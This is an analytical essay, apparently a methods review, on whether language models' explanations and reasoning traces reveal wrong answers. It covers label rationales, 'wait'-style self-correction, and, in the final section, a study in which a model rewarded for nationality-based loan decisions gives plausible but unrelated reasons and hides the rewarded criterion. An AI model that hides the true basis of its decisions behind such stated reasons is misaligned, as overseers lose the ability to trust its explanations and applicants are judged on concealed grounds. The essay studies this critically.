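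What the asymmetry shows depends on which label the signs refer to. If they refer to the model's own label, its explanations of wrong answers contain unusually many words that count against those answers, and a reader could use this to spot errors. If they refer to the classifier's label, much of the asymmetry is nearly automatic. Whenever the classifier is right and the model is wrong, an explanation that supports the model's answer well will include words that count against the classifier's label. The asymmetry would then show mainly that the model's explanations match its answers.

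### Results for the four datasets

Patil first released the study as RACE, which used logistic regression as the classifier and four datasets. Wiki Ontology contains short descriptions to sort into categories such as album, company and film. AG News has news items on four topics, IMDB has positive and negative film reviews, and GoEmotions has text to label with fine-grained emotions. The table gives coverage for correct labels minus coverage for wrong ones, in percentage points.

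| Dataset | Supporting words, token matching | Supporting words, exact matching | Contradicting words, token matching | Contradicting words, exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki Ontology | +21.3 | +21.8 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| AG News | +6.2 | +5.8 | −9.2 | −9.5 |
| IMDB | +3.1 | +11.8 | −1.6 | −4.4 |
| GoEmotions | +1.6 | +6.7 | +0.2 | +2.0 |

On a list of five words, a difference of 21 points is about one extra word per explanation, and a difference of 6 points is one extra word in roughly every three explanations. For the first three datasets, all the 95% intervals exclude zero. For GoEmotions only the +6.7 does. (Patil also lists p-values such as 0.993 beside intervals that exclude zero. They can't be ordinary p-values, so the intervals are the better guide.)

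The IMDB result depends heavily on the matching rule. The difference for supporting words is nearly four times as large with exact matching as with token matching, even though both rules compare the same explanations with the same kind of word list. It would be unwise to read much into the size of that effect.

The Wiki Ontology intervals are too wide for the reported number of texts. The later version of the paper reports 70,000 texts for this dataset and an accuracy of 96.9%, which means about 2,200 wrong labels. With that many, the interval for supporting words could be at most about 4 points wide, even if coverage varied as much as possible. But the interval in the earlier version runs from 14.3 to 28.0 points. It most likely came from a much smaller sample, with perhaps 200 wrong labels or fewer. The difference is still clearly above zero, but the estimate is much less precise than 70,000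 texts would suggest.

The revision leaves out GoEmotions, the dataset where the pattern failed, and describes the pattern as consistent across datasets, which is true of the three that remain. It adds a second classifier, a linear support vector machine, and repeats the analysis with lists of three, five and seven words; the earlier version used only five. It also drops a looser matching rule that accepted similar spellings and had raised coverage throughout. The asymmetry holds with both classifiers and all three list lengths.

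Patil's interpretation changed too. In the earlier version, Patil writes that the contradicting words in explanations of errors raise the question of whether explanations are faithful or "merely post-hoc justifications". In the revision, Patil suggests that explanations follow the evidence in the text "rather than functioning purely as a post-hoc narrative". We can't decide between these views from word counts, because a model that chose its label for an unrelated reason could still pick out words from the text that fit it afterwards, and its explanation would then contain the same words.

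### Long explanations and restated labels

A long explanation mentions more of a text's words, whether or not they support the label. The invented review has eight content words, so an explanation that repeats six of them at random will mention, on average, 75% of any three words on a tester's list. Coverage of 75% for the supporting words would then be no better than chance. A tester can check for this by drawing random words from the same text, matched for how common they are, and measuring how often the explanation mentions them. Patil did not run this comparison or adjust for length.

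Length alone can't explain the results for the first three datasets, because longer explanations of correct answers would raise coverage of both kinds of word, and coverage of contradicting words fell. Length could still have inflated or hidden part of each difference. On GoEmotions with exact matching, both differences are positive, as they would be if explanations of correct answers were just longer, though the interval for contradicting words includes zero.

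Restating the label is a more serious problem for Wiki Ontology. A description of an album very probably contains the word "album", and a classifier will probably treat that word as strong support for the label. An explanation consisting only of "this text describes an album" therefore contains a supporting word but gives no reason. If the model wrongly answers "company", its restatement no longer matches the classifier's word. Restatement alone could therefore produce part of the 21-point difference. The problem should be smaller for AG News and smaller again for IMDB, where reviewers seldom write "positive" or "negative". With token matching, the differences for supporting words shrink in the same order, but this is only suggestive because the datasets differ in many other ways. Patil could have tested the effect of restatement by deleting the category names from the word lists and counting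 again, but did not.

Researchers had already worked on this problem with earlier models. *RORA* (2024) points out that a bad rationale can score very well on measures of informativeness by repeating the label that a second model has to predict. *REV* (2022) describes one remedy, leakage-adjusted simulatability, which Hase and colleagues introduced in 2020. Like the score that Mayne and colleagues use, it measures how much a rationale helps a second model guess the first model's answer, but it does so separately for rationales that give the label away and for those that don't, then averages the two results. A related score by Wiegreffe and colleagues uses the true label instead of the model's and doesn't adjust for leakage. *RORA* also notes that the leakage-adjusted score is undefined when every rationale gives the label away.

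Rationales from current models may come close to that limit. *READER* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a text is by a human or an AI and writes a rationale for its verdict. After the researchers removed the words for "AI" and "human" from the rationales, a separate classifier could still recover the verdict with 99.8% accuracy. A rationale can therefore reveal the label without naming it, and predicting the model's answer from its rationale can be nearly trivial even when nobody knows whether the answer is true. This isn't a fault in itself, since a rationale should support its verdict.

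### The classifier's list is one account among several

The words that a linear classifier picks out depend on how it works. Patil removed stop words, the very common words that programs often discard before analysing a text. Stop-word lists usually include "not", so a review that calls a film "not good" may reach the classifier as "good". An explanation that correctly cites "not good" as criticism would then seem to cite a word in the film's favour.

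Words that occur together can also distort the weights. If reviewers who write "superb" usually also write "performance", the classifier can put nearly all the weight on "superb" and leave "performance" with a weight near zero, or even a negative one. "Performance" would still predict positive reviews if it were counted separately in a two-by-two table. A low weight therefore means that the word adds little to the other words, though it may still be informative on its own.

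Patil used the support vector machine to check whether the results depended on the choice of classifier. This check is rather weak, because both classifiers add up weights for the same words and phrases and are likely to agree on most of them. A classifier that can use combinations of features would be a more independent reference. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses one on financial data: LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. It then applies SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its features, to both LightGBM and the language models. The language models' explanations can then be compared with the features that influence LightGBM's predictions and with those that influence the language models' own answers. These two comparisons can disagree. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), for instance, models screening prompts for risk cited attempted jailbreaks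 most often, although two other features influenced their decisions more.

Patil looked for a link between the classifier's words and the model's behaviour by deleting words from the AG News items and asking the model for new labels. Deleting the top supporting words barely changed the model's accuracy, which went from 84.7% to 84.75%. Accuracy was 85.4% after deleting random words and 87.7% after deleting contradicting words. Patil used random words as a baseline only in this test. The three-point improvement suggests that the contradicting words misled the model, as Patil argues. But if those words were the ones that contradicted the classifier's label, deleting them also made each text look more like an example of that label, which would raise accuracy whenever the classifier was better at the task than the model.

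### Predicting errors from a rationale's wording

Patil's classifier takes the text as input, and the explanation is used only at the matching step. In their study of mathematics lessons, Ahtisham and colleagues instead gave their classifiers only the rationale and had them predict whether the accompanying label was correct. This method needs no outside list of good evidence, because the classifiers learn from the outcomes which wording goes with correct labels.

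The study used GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify six "talk moves", such as restating a pupil's words or pressing for reasoning, in 63 transcripts of school lessons. The prompt asked for a rationale only when the model found a move, so the rationales can reveal moves that a model wrongly reported but not moves that it missed.

The classifier that reached 81.1% accuracy was a random forest of 100 decision trees. Assuming that every label is correct would give about 54%. Four other classifiers reached between 77.4% and 78.7%. Ahtisham and colleagues name one of these, logistic regression, as their baseline, so when they report outperforming baselines, they are comparing classifiers with one another.

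Of 6,110 held-out labels, about 2,810 were wrong. The random forest flagged about 2,140 of these, along with about 480 correct labels, so it could be useful for choosing which labels people should check. If researchers accepted the unflagged labels and sent the rest to people, the error rate among accepted labels would be 19%, compared with 46% for all labels, and people would have to check 43% of the labels.

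Ahtisham and colleagues mention only a random split in their preprint, but the published version says that they kept each transcript entirely on one side of the split. Their training set has 24,190 rationales, whereas a plain 80% split would have given 24,240, which is consistent with splitting by transcript. The classifier therefore didn't score well by recognising remarks from its training data, and the results hold for new lessons from the same collection, though they haven't been tested on other school subjects.

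The most informative wording differed from move to move:

| Move | More common with correct labels | More common with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing for reasoning | justify, because, explain why | share, thinking, thoughts |
| Revoicing | paraphrases, repeats, wording | question, check, understanding |
| Pressing for accuracy | precise, specific, term | check, confirm, correctness |
| Keeping everyone together | class, shared, orienting | agreement, explain, question |
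| Getting students to relate | classmate, peer, react | connect, link, interaction |

Many of the words in the middle column come close to defining the move. A rationale that mentions a classmate fits "getting students to relate to another's ideas". One that describes a teacher connecting an answer to the previous problem doesn't fit, because it involves no second student. For restating, "verbatim" predicted a correct label, and one rationale for a wrong label describes the teacher "changing the words". Someone who knew the definition could reject that label without any statistics. The best explanation of why the method works may be that the model often describes the remark accurately but then gives it the wrong label.

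It also casts doubt on the more psychological interpretation of Ahtisham and colleagues, who take words such as "think" in rationales for wrong labels as a sign that the model is narrating its own thoughts to cover a lack of logic. But the rationale they print for a wrong "pressing for reasoning" label is about the pupils' thinking, which the teacher has asked them to write about. "Because" may likewise be common in rationales about pressing for reasoning simply because the teacher is asking for reasons.

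These words also reveal which move the model chose. Some moves are much harder to label than others, so a classifier could predict correctness from the move alone. In an invented example, half of all labels are "pressing for accuracy", of which 90% are correct, and half are "pressing for reasoning", of which 18% are correct, so 54% are correct overall. A classifier that only identified the move from the rationale would be right 86% of the time, more often than the random forest was, even though the rationales added nothing to the labels. The study therefore needs a baseline that predicts correctness from the label alone, which Ahtisham and colleagues do not report.

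Ahtisham and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each move, which holds the label fixed. The F1 scores were 0.86 for pressing for accuracy, 0.78 for restating, 0.48 for pressing for reasoning and 0.46 for getting students to relate. These scores are hard to interpret without the share of correct labels for each move. If that share is p, a classifier that calls every label correct scores 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.86 when p is 75% and 0.46 when p is 30%. For getting students to relate, Ahtisham and colleagues present the rise from 0.15 with the general classifier to 0.46 with the specialised one as recovered signal. A classifier could achieve the same rise by calling more labels correct, without getting better at telling correct labels from incorrect ones. The contrast between "verbatim" and "clarify" for restating is better evidence that wording matters when the label is fixed, but it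 doesn't show how much.

The comparison across models has the same weakness. F1 exceeded 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3 but was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that Claude's wrong rationales read more like its right ones, and that better writing may make errors harder to detect in future. That could well be true, but F1 would also be lower if a smaller share of Claude's labels were correct.

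The paper counts hedges and other word families per 100 words, so a longer rationale doesn't automatically score higher. It describes no similar adjustment for the classifiers and doesn't report how well length alone would predict correctness.

One experiment could answer most of these questions for both studies. A tester would train one classifier to predict whether the model's label is correct from the text, the label and the length of the rationale, and a second classifier that also uses the rationale's wording. If the second classifier predicts better on new texts, the wording adds information that the first classifier didn't get from the other inputs.

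## When a model writes "wait" and reconsiders

In the study of mathematics lessons, hedging words such as "might" were more common in rationales for wrong labels. A model working through a problem sometimes gives a more direct sign of trouble by writing "wait", stating that something is wrong and trying another approach. DeepSeek highlighted such passages in its 2025 report on the model R1, and people now call them "aha moments". They look reassuring because the model seems to have caught its own mistake. The statement that something is wrong is also a cited cue, so we can check how often the final answer is correct when it appears.

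d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, did this for more than a million attempts. They conclude that changes of course are rare and generally harm accuracy. In their data, answers to mathematics problems were indeed wrong more often when the model had changed course. But much of this difference comes from the problems on which the changes occurred, and the remainder doesn't show that changing course did any harm.

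### The tasks and models

The study used three tasks. The first was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. The second was 130 cryptic crossword clues, such as "Front of ship; bend (3)", whose answer is BOW. The third was 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the solver slides vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out. The Rush Hour prompt required the shortest solution and, if several were equally short, the first in alphabetical order. This requirement may help explain why the main model almost never solved one.

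The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained it on each task by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote before a rewarded answer. They tested 20 versions from different stages of training. Each version attempted every problem eight times at each of four temperatures, which set how randomly the model chooses each word. At a temperature of zero, it always chooses the most likely one. This produced 320,000 attempts at mathematics, 320,000 at Rush Hour and 83,200 at crosswords. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, added 160,000 mathematics attempts each. For comparison, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which they had not trained.

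### How GPT-4o labelled changes of strategy

The study calls a change of strategy a shift, and the word "wait" alone did not count as one. A program first searched the chain of thought for words and phrases from a long list, including "wait", "actually", "scratch that" and "doesn't fit". If it found one, GPT-4o judged whether the model had then revised its approach, for example by rejecting a candidate answer or switching method. If GPT-4o's judgment was uncertain, the attempt counted as having no shift. People who read 100 responses without any of the listed words or phrases found no shifts, so the list seems to miss few.

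The evidence that people agree with GPT-4o's labels is thin. On 20 examples, GPT-4o matched the majority vote of human volunteers 18 times, a kappa of 0.79. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro call this comparable to agreement between experts, but one more mismatch would have lowered kappa to about 0.69. The volunteers agreed much less with one another (average kappa 0.42). They were also told to count only a change of method, while GPT-4o could also count the correction of an earlier idea.

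Labels with a decent kappa can still be seriously biased. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), human experts and two language models marked revisions in 60 sentences, some written before reinforcement learning and some after it. One of the models agreed with the experts fairly well (kappa 0.64), but in its labels revisions fell from 26.0% to 12.9% with training, while in the experts' labels they rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. This is a reason to be cautious about d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's finding that shifts do not become more frequent with training.

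The model also made some of the shifts because it was instructed to. The crossword prompt included an instruction to start again with the words "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed.

### Accuracy with and without a shift

| Model | Task | Attempts with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
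| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

On mathematics, all five models were right much less often when they changed strategy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the lift is 0.45 and the likelihood ratio is 0.35. Announcing a change is therefore quite informative, unlike the atypical eyes that the clinicians cited, but it is evidence that the answer is wrong.

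Crosswords are the exception, with a difference of +10.5 points, but a later table that splits the same 83,200 attempts by the model's uncertainty gives −6.2. The positive figure is more credible because the separate results for the four temperatures add up to it exactly. The later table also gives a different figure for mathematics (−19.8 points instead of −18.4), so it probably uses another version of the labels.

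The crossword advantage may not reflect any skill at self-correction. One of the successful shifts that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro print is for the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish". The prompt includes the same clue as a worked example, with a false start, a correction and the answer INSOLE, and the model repeats the correction almost word for word. Each clue had 640 attempts, and only 204 crossword attempts with a shift were correct, so copying this one solution could explain much of the advantage. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same clue, the advantage shrank to 3.3 points, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.26).

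The figures for DeepSeek-R1 also conflict. The main text gives a shift rate of at most 0.25% on mathematics and describes the accuracy after a shift as unstable because shifts are so rare. But the detailed results list rates between 4.7% and 5.2%, with matching counts, such as 188 shifts in 4,000 attempts, and the discussion in the appendix is consistent with them. The rate is therefore almost certainly about 5%, which means that R1's low accuracy after a shift is based on nearly 1,000 attempts across five temperatures and is not especially unstable.

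A third conflict appears in a check that used other ways of detecting shifts. At the highest temperature, GPT-4o labeled 0.3% of mathematics attempts as containing a shift in this check, compared with 2.2% in the main analysis. Searching only for the listed words marked 1.2%, which is fewer than the main analysis found with its stricter rule, so the check can't be using the same labels. The check does suggest that the words alone are a weaker sign of a wrong answer than a judged change of strategy. Attempts with one of the words were correct 26.1% of the time and those without 30.1%, a difference of 4 points, compared with 14 points for judged shifts.

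### A matched baseline for the three tasks

When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro pool the three tasks for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.57% of attempts with a shift are correct, compared with 16.44% of those without. At face value, accuracy is about five-sixths lower in attempts with a shift.

But 83% of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. Only 41% of the attempts without a shift were at Rush Hour, and that group included many more mathematics problems. The pooled comparison would therefore show a large difference even if shifts had no relation to success within any task.

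A matched baseline corrects for this. It is the accuracy we would expect in the attempts with a shift if, within each task, they had done exactly as well as the attempts without one:

matched baseline = Σ (share of all shifts that occur in the task) × (accuracy without a shift in that task)

The counts below follow from the study's percentages.

| Task | Attempts with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Expected correct | Actually correct |
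|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1,015 | 9.6% | 97 | 204 |
| Mathematics | 8,466 | 32.7% | 2,768 | 1,215 |
| Rush Hour | 45,818 | under 0.1% | about 10 | about 1 |
| Total | 55,299 | | about 2,875 | about 1,420 |

The matched baseline is 2,875 out of 55,299, or 5.2%. The actual rate of 2.57% falls short of this baseline by about half, rather than by five-sixths. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from mathematics.

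D'Aliberti and Ribeiro give a p-value below 10⁻¹¹⁹⁸ for the pooled difference. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the mixture of tasks as the explanation. The p-value is also far too small, because it treats 723,200 attempts as independent when they come from only 1,130 problems. At temperature zero, the eight attempts by one version of the model at one problem should be nearly identical.

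### Comparing attempts at the same problem

The same confusion can arise within a task. If a model changes strategy mostly on hard mathematics problems, the attempts in which it does so will be wrong more often, even if changing strategy has no effect on accuracy. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) describes this pattern in two small models trained on R1's output. On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the models used words such as "wait" and "hmm" more often as problems got harder, and their accuracy fell as they used more of these words.

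d'Aliberti and Ribeiro dealt with difficulty by comparing attempts at the same problem. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a correct answer, and gave each problem its own starting level. They then calculated how much the predicted probability changes, on average, when the attempt contains a shift.

| Mathematics attempts by | Raw shortfall with a shift | Shortfall with the problem held fixed |
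|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.4 points | 8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.9 points | 8.3 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 17.6 points | 5.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B pooled | 27.9 points | 14.6 points |

The adjustment removes more than half of the gap for each model. The gap shrinks most for Qwen2.5-7B, which has twice the raw gap of the smaller Qwen model but the same adjusted gap.

In another mismatch, the pooled row's adjusted gap is larger than either model's, although an average of the two would fall between them. This is probably because the regression controls for the problem but not the model. Llama shifts strategy more than three times as often as Qwen2.5-7B and solves fewer problems, so a shift partly indicates that the attempt is Llama's.

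The adjusted figures average over all attempts, including those at problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves, where a shift can't make much difference. The gap on problems where shifts occur could therefore be larger or smaller than 8.3 points. The appendix tables for Qwen2.5-1.5B at the lower temperatures don't show which, because the adjusted effect they list is just the raw gap multiplied by the share of attempts with a shift. At temperature zero, for instance, 23.64 points times 1.866% gives the listed 0.44 points.

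Another result fits the view that shifts tend to mark hard problems. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also prompted the models to reconsider and try again. For Qwen2.5-7B at temperature zero, the second try was correct 25.6% of the time when the first had contained a shift, and 67.1% when it hadn't. They present this as confirmation that shifts go with failure even when the second answer is scored instead of the first. But if some problems are harder than others, both tries will tend to fail on the same ones.

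### Why self-correction can go with wrong answers

Even if the 8.3-point difference is real, mistakes could explain it. A model has more reason to write "wait" when it has just made a mistake, and an attempt that contains a mistake is more likely to fail whatever the model does next. To test whether the model would have done better to keep going, we would need to compare attempts at the same problem that contain the same mistake, with and without "wait".

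In an invented example, a model attempts one problem 100 times and makes a mistake in 30 of the attempts. It writes "wait" after 20 of the mistakes and corrects half of those. It also writes "wait" in 20 attempts that contain no mistake, checks its work and continues without introducing one. Mistakes that it doesn't correct lead to a wrong answer.

| | Attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Slip, model writes "wait" | 20 | 10 |
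| Slip, no "wait" | 10 | 0 |
| No slip, model writes "wait" | 20 | 20 |
| No slip, no "wait" | 50 | 50 |

Of the 40 attempts that contain "wait", 30 are correct (75%), compared with 50 of the 60 without it (83.3%). The gap is 8.3 points, the same as for Qwen2.5-1.5B, yet reconsidering raised the number of correct answers from 70 to 80. So "wait" can predict failure even when reconsidering prevents some failures.

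There is good evidence that at least one model writes "wait" in response to mistakes. Kou and colleagues copied the beginnings of correct solutions, inserted one arithmetic error into each copy, and had OLMo-3 7B, an open model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, continue both versions. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of the cases with an error and 25.4% of those without. Before the reinforcement learning, the rates were 47.1% and 19.9%. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, problem difficulty can't explain the difference.

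The likelihood ratio for an error is therefore 2.9 after training, compared with 2.4 before it. Even so, most occurrences of "wait" could be false alarms. If one step in ten contained an error, for example, only about 24% of the steps followed by "wait" would be wrong. The test also checks only for a recent error, so it doesn't show whether the final answer will be right.

That depends on whether the model can fix what it notices. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5, a much older model, detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A model can also abandon good work. *RiskCueBench* (2026) reports that when models predicted risks from the early part of a video, accuracy was 15 to 26 points lower in cases where they corrected themselves. Some corrections failed to repair a misperception, and others replaced a sound judgement with speculation. In the invented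 example, if reconsidering also spoiled 10 of the 20 good attempts, the total would fall back to 70, erasing the benefit. Observing when a model chooses to reconsider doesn't show whether it more often fixes errors or abandons good work, so testing this requires making the model reconsider.

### Telling the model to reconsider

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro tested second tries by querying the model again with the same settings and adding a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second try corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong. Accuracy on crosswords rose by only 0.45 points, and almost all Rush Hour puzzles remained unsolved.

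This avoids self-selection, because the model reconsiders every time and not only when something has gone wrong. It shows that the same sentence can accompany failure when the model writes it and improvement when a researcher adds it. But on mathematics, while Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points in a smaller sample, Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.2. That loss is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that prompting "reliably improves accuracy".

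The experiment also lacks a control, since d'Aliberti and Ribeiro describe no second try without the added sentence. Luck can't explain the whole gain, because a fresh attempt from the original prompt would be right 32.2% of the time on average, the same as the first. But the gain might come from the extra length. The mathematics prompt limited the model to 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and if the model could see its first attempt, the second try let it continue past that limit. A better control would give the model the same second try with a neutral word instead of the added sentence. Kou and colleagues used "Next," as the neutral word in one of their training experiments, which compared models that had learned to open sentences with it to models that had learned to open them with "Wait,".

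*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that adding "Wait" barely changed the accuracy of a model that handles images and text, which went from 79.8% to 79.9%.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro suggest prompting the model only when it is uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probabilities over many possible next words. In the fifth of mathematics attempts with the highest entropy, the second try gained 15.4 points, compared with 5.8 points in the rest. The missing control matters even more here. Some of these high-entropy attempts will be unusually bad attempts at problems that the model normally solves, so any second try would improve on them.

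Their own regression supports this doubt. When they held the problem and the first result fixed, entropy hardly predicted whether the second mathematics answer was right. The odds of a right answer rose by 2% with a one-standard-deviation increase in entropy, which chance could explain. In a smaller experiment with 500 problems and three other wordings, the odds more than doubled for the same increase. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the case for prompting only when the model is uncertain seems unsettled.

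*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested the opportunity to reconsider more directly, by having models solve spatial puzzles step by step, with or without permission to undo their moves. With permission, several weaker models gained 1.1 to 2.7 points, but stronger ones lost 1.8 to 5.8. GPT-OSS 120B finished more puzzles when it could undo moves but got fewer of them right. Because the researchers controlled whether the models could backtrack, the losses can't be explained only by models backtracking more on hard puzzles.

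### Models that write "wait" often

The models that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained are small and may be poor subjects for a study of "wait". Kou and colleagues traced the word through 120 models and model versions and found that it mostly comes from training texts that contain worked reasoning. They looked at 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly used the word, often one from the Qwen2.5 family. In 17 of them, the word remained nearly absent, although accuracy typically rose by about 43 points. But 13 of 14 models that started without the word and then learned from reasoning texts began to use it. Training texts may therefore explain why the Qwen models rarely changed course, and the finding may not hold for reasoning models in general.

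The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 was meant to address this, but R1 scored only about 53% on mathematics in that experiment. Kou and colleagues measured 89.5% on the same problems for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. The shorter length limit or the strict answer format may have lowered R1's score, and a length limit would most affect a model that reconsiders.

That 32-billion-parameter model writes "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, or about 13 times in a 4,000-token solution. When nearly every solution includes the word, its presence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its timing is more useful. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) marked where Qwen3-8B reconsidered or retracted something in 6,000 attempts at AIME problems. A single early revision was often compatible with a correct answer, while wrong solutions more often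 contained substantial revisions that continued and clustered near the end.

The use of "wait" may also depend on when it appears. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability that a model assigns to its answer as it writes, and finds a point where this probability jumps. Before the jump, "wait" usually introduces an alternative or develops a thought, while after it the model mostly double-checks or restates a solution it has already reached. Counting both uses together will obscure how well either one predicts the outcome.

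In at least one study, reconsidering did predict success. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that reasons in its internal states instead of in words. The researchers counted a reversal when the model favoured one answer for at least three steps, then favoured another for at least three steps and ended on it. This happened on 32% of questions, and accuracy on those questions was 34% higher than on the others. The 34% must be a relative difference, roughly 52% accuracy against 39%, because 52% of the reversals ended on the right answer. A difference of 34 percentage points would put accuracy on the other questions at 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options.

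In 72% of reversals, the answer the model abandoned was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. This makes error correction a plausible explanation. The paper goes further and attributes the higher accuracy to the revision itself, but the questions with and without reversals may differ in other ways, as the mathematics problems did. The study also measured changes in the model's answer, which it never announced, so it doesn't show that a written "wait" would have predicted success.

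## Loan decisions in which the stated reasons were not the rewarded ones

In the cases so far, researchers had to work out afterwards what a model's answers depended on. *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi et al., 2025) instead trained a model to base its decisions on one feature the researchers chose. The model judged loan applications, and in the main experiment it earned a reward for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. It learned to do this almost without error, but it explained its decisions by citing steady jobs, small deficits and approaching retirement.

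Arditi and colleagues describe the work as "incomplete, and not up to the rigorous standards of a publication". All the results come from one chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters.

### How the model learned to prefer Canadians

A program generated the applicants by choosing their attributes at random. Each was American or Canadian, male or female, and between 20 and 80 years old, with one of three levels of education, one of five occupations and an income between $50,000 and $65,000. Yearly expenses were usually within $2,000 of income, so some applicants had a small surplus and others a small deficit. All of them wanted to borrow $5,000.

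The model was prompted to act as a loan officer, assess whether the applicant was likely to repay, and write an analysis followed by "approve" or "reject". The prompt included no preference for either nationality. During training, the model wrote eight responses to each application. A response earned up to 2 points for the right decision and up to 1 point for following the format, but nothing for the content of its reasoning.

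The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, its decisions followed nationality about 99.5% of the time. It used the words "Canadian" or "American" in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, typically when restating the applicant's details. According to Arditi and colleagues, it never gave nationality as a reason.

Arditi and colleagues print the model's responses to two loan applications that differ only in nationality, to show the reasons it gave instead of the rewarded ones. In both, the applicant is a 65-year-old administrator with a bachelor's degree, an income of $63,265 and expenses of $64,355.

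| | Canadian applicant | American applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit of $1,090 | Too small to be a major concern | A possible sign of financial strain |
| Loan of $5,000 | Small compared with income | A significant portion of income |
| Age of 65 | Stated but not used | May be close to retirement |
| Job and degree | Signs of stability and creditworthiness | Good signs, but outweighed |
| Decision | Approve | Reject |

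Either response would pass as ordinary caution or generosity. The reasons are ones that real lenders give, the facts are in the application (although the model gives the American's deficit as $1,190), and the decision follows from the reasons. But the model has no fixed standard for what counts as a small loan. The loan is about 8% of the applicant's income in both cases, and the model can describe 8% as small or not. Someone who reads only one response has no reason to suspect this, just as the Chapmans' clinicians had no figures for patients without the sign.

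Arditi and colleagues also trained the model on rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. It learned all of them except one that favoured applicants with only a high school degree. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response cited the rewarded attribute to justify the decision. Responses that did so remained fairly uncommon for most attributes, even those that would have been acceptable to cite, such as education.

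The judge's labels are uncertain. When the rule was to approve applicants with a deficit, the model wrote that a surplus of $90 left "very little room for additional debt" and that a deficit of $940 was not significant. The judge counted this as using net income, although a reader would not guess the rule from it. Arditi and colleagues therefore think their method makes the reasoning look more faithful than it is. But in one of their printed examples, the judge made the opposite error. It labeled a response as not using education, although the response based its approval on the applicant's "stable job and educational background".

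### Approval rates given the cited reason

The right decision in this experiment is the rewarded one. Nobody repays or defaults, so the data can't show whether a reason predicts repayment, but they could show whether it predicts the rewarded decision or the model's own. Because the program drew attributes independently, having a stable job or a deficit can't predict the rewarded decision when the rule is nationality. But the model's mention of such a fact can predict it if the model mentions it more often for one nationality.

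The figures below are invented, except for the 99.5% agreement with the rule. The model approves 995 of 1,000 Canadians and 5 of 1,000 Americans.

| Applications approved | "The loan is small for this income" | "The applicant has a stable job" |
|---|---|---|
| Canadians, reason cited | 796 of 800 | 796 of 800 |
| Canadians, reason not cited | 199 of 200 | 199 of 200 |
| Americans, reason cited | 1 of 200 | 4 of 800 |
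| Americans, reason not cited | 4 of 800 | 1 of 200 |
| All, reason cited | 797 of 1,000 (79.7%) | 800 of 1,600 (50%) |
| All, reason not cited | 203 of 1,000 (20.3%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Lift over all applications | 1.59 | 1.00 |
| Lift within each nationality | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Citing a stable job doesn't predict approval, either over all applications or within each nationality. Citing a small loan predicts approval only because the model does so mostly for Canadians. Its lift is 1.59 over all applications but disappears within each nationality. A tester who checked only the overall figure might wrongly conclude that the model had found a good sign of creditworthiness.

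The published results don't allow this calculation, because Arditi and colleagues don't report how often the model cited each reason for each nationality or count approvals by cited reason. But within each nationality, no common reason could have made much difference, because nationality matched the decision in all but about 10 of the 2,000 applications (99.5% agreement). If the model cited a reason for 200 Canadians and 200 Americans, for example, it must have approved at least 190 of those Canadians and at most 10 of those Americans. Arditi and colleagues have released their code, so someone could generate the responses again and count.

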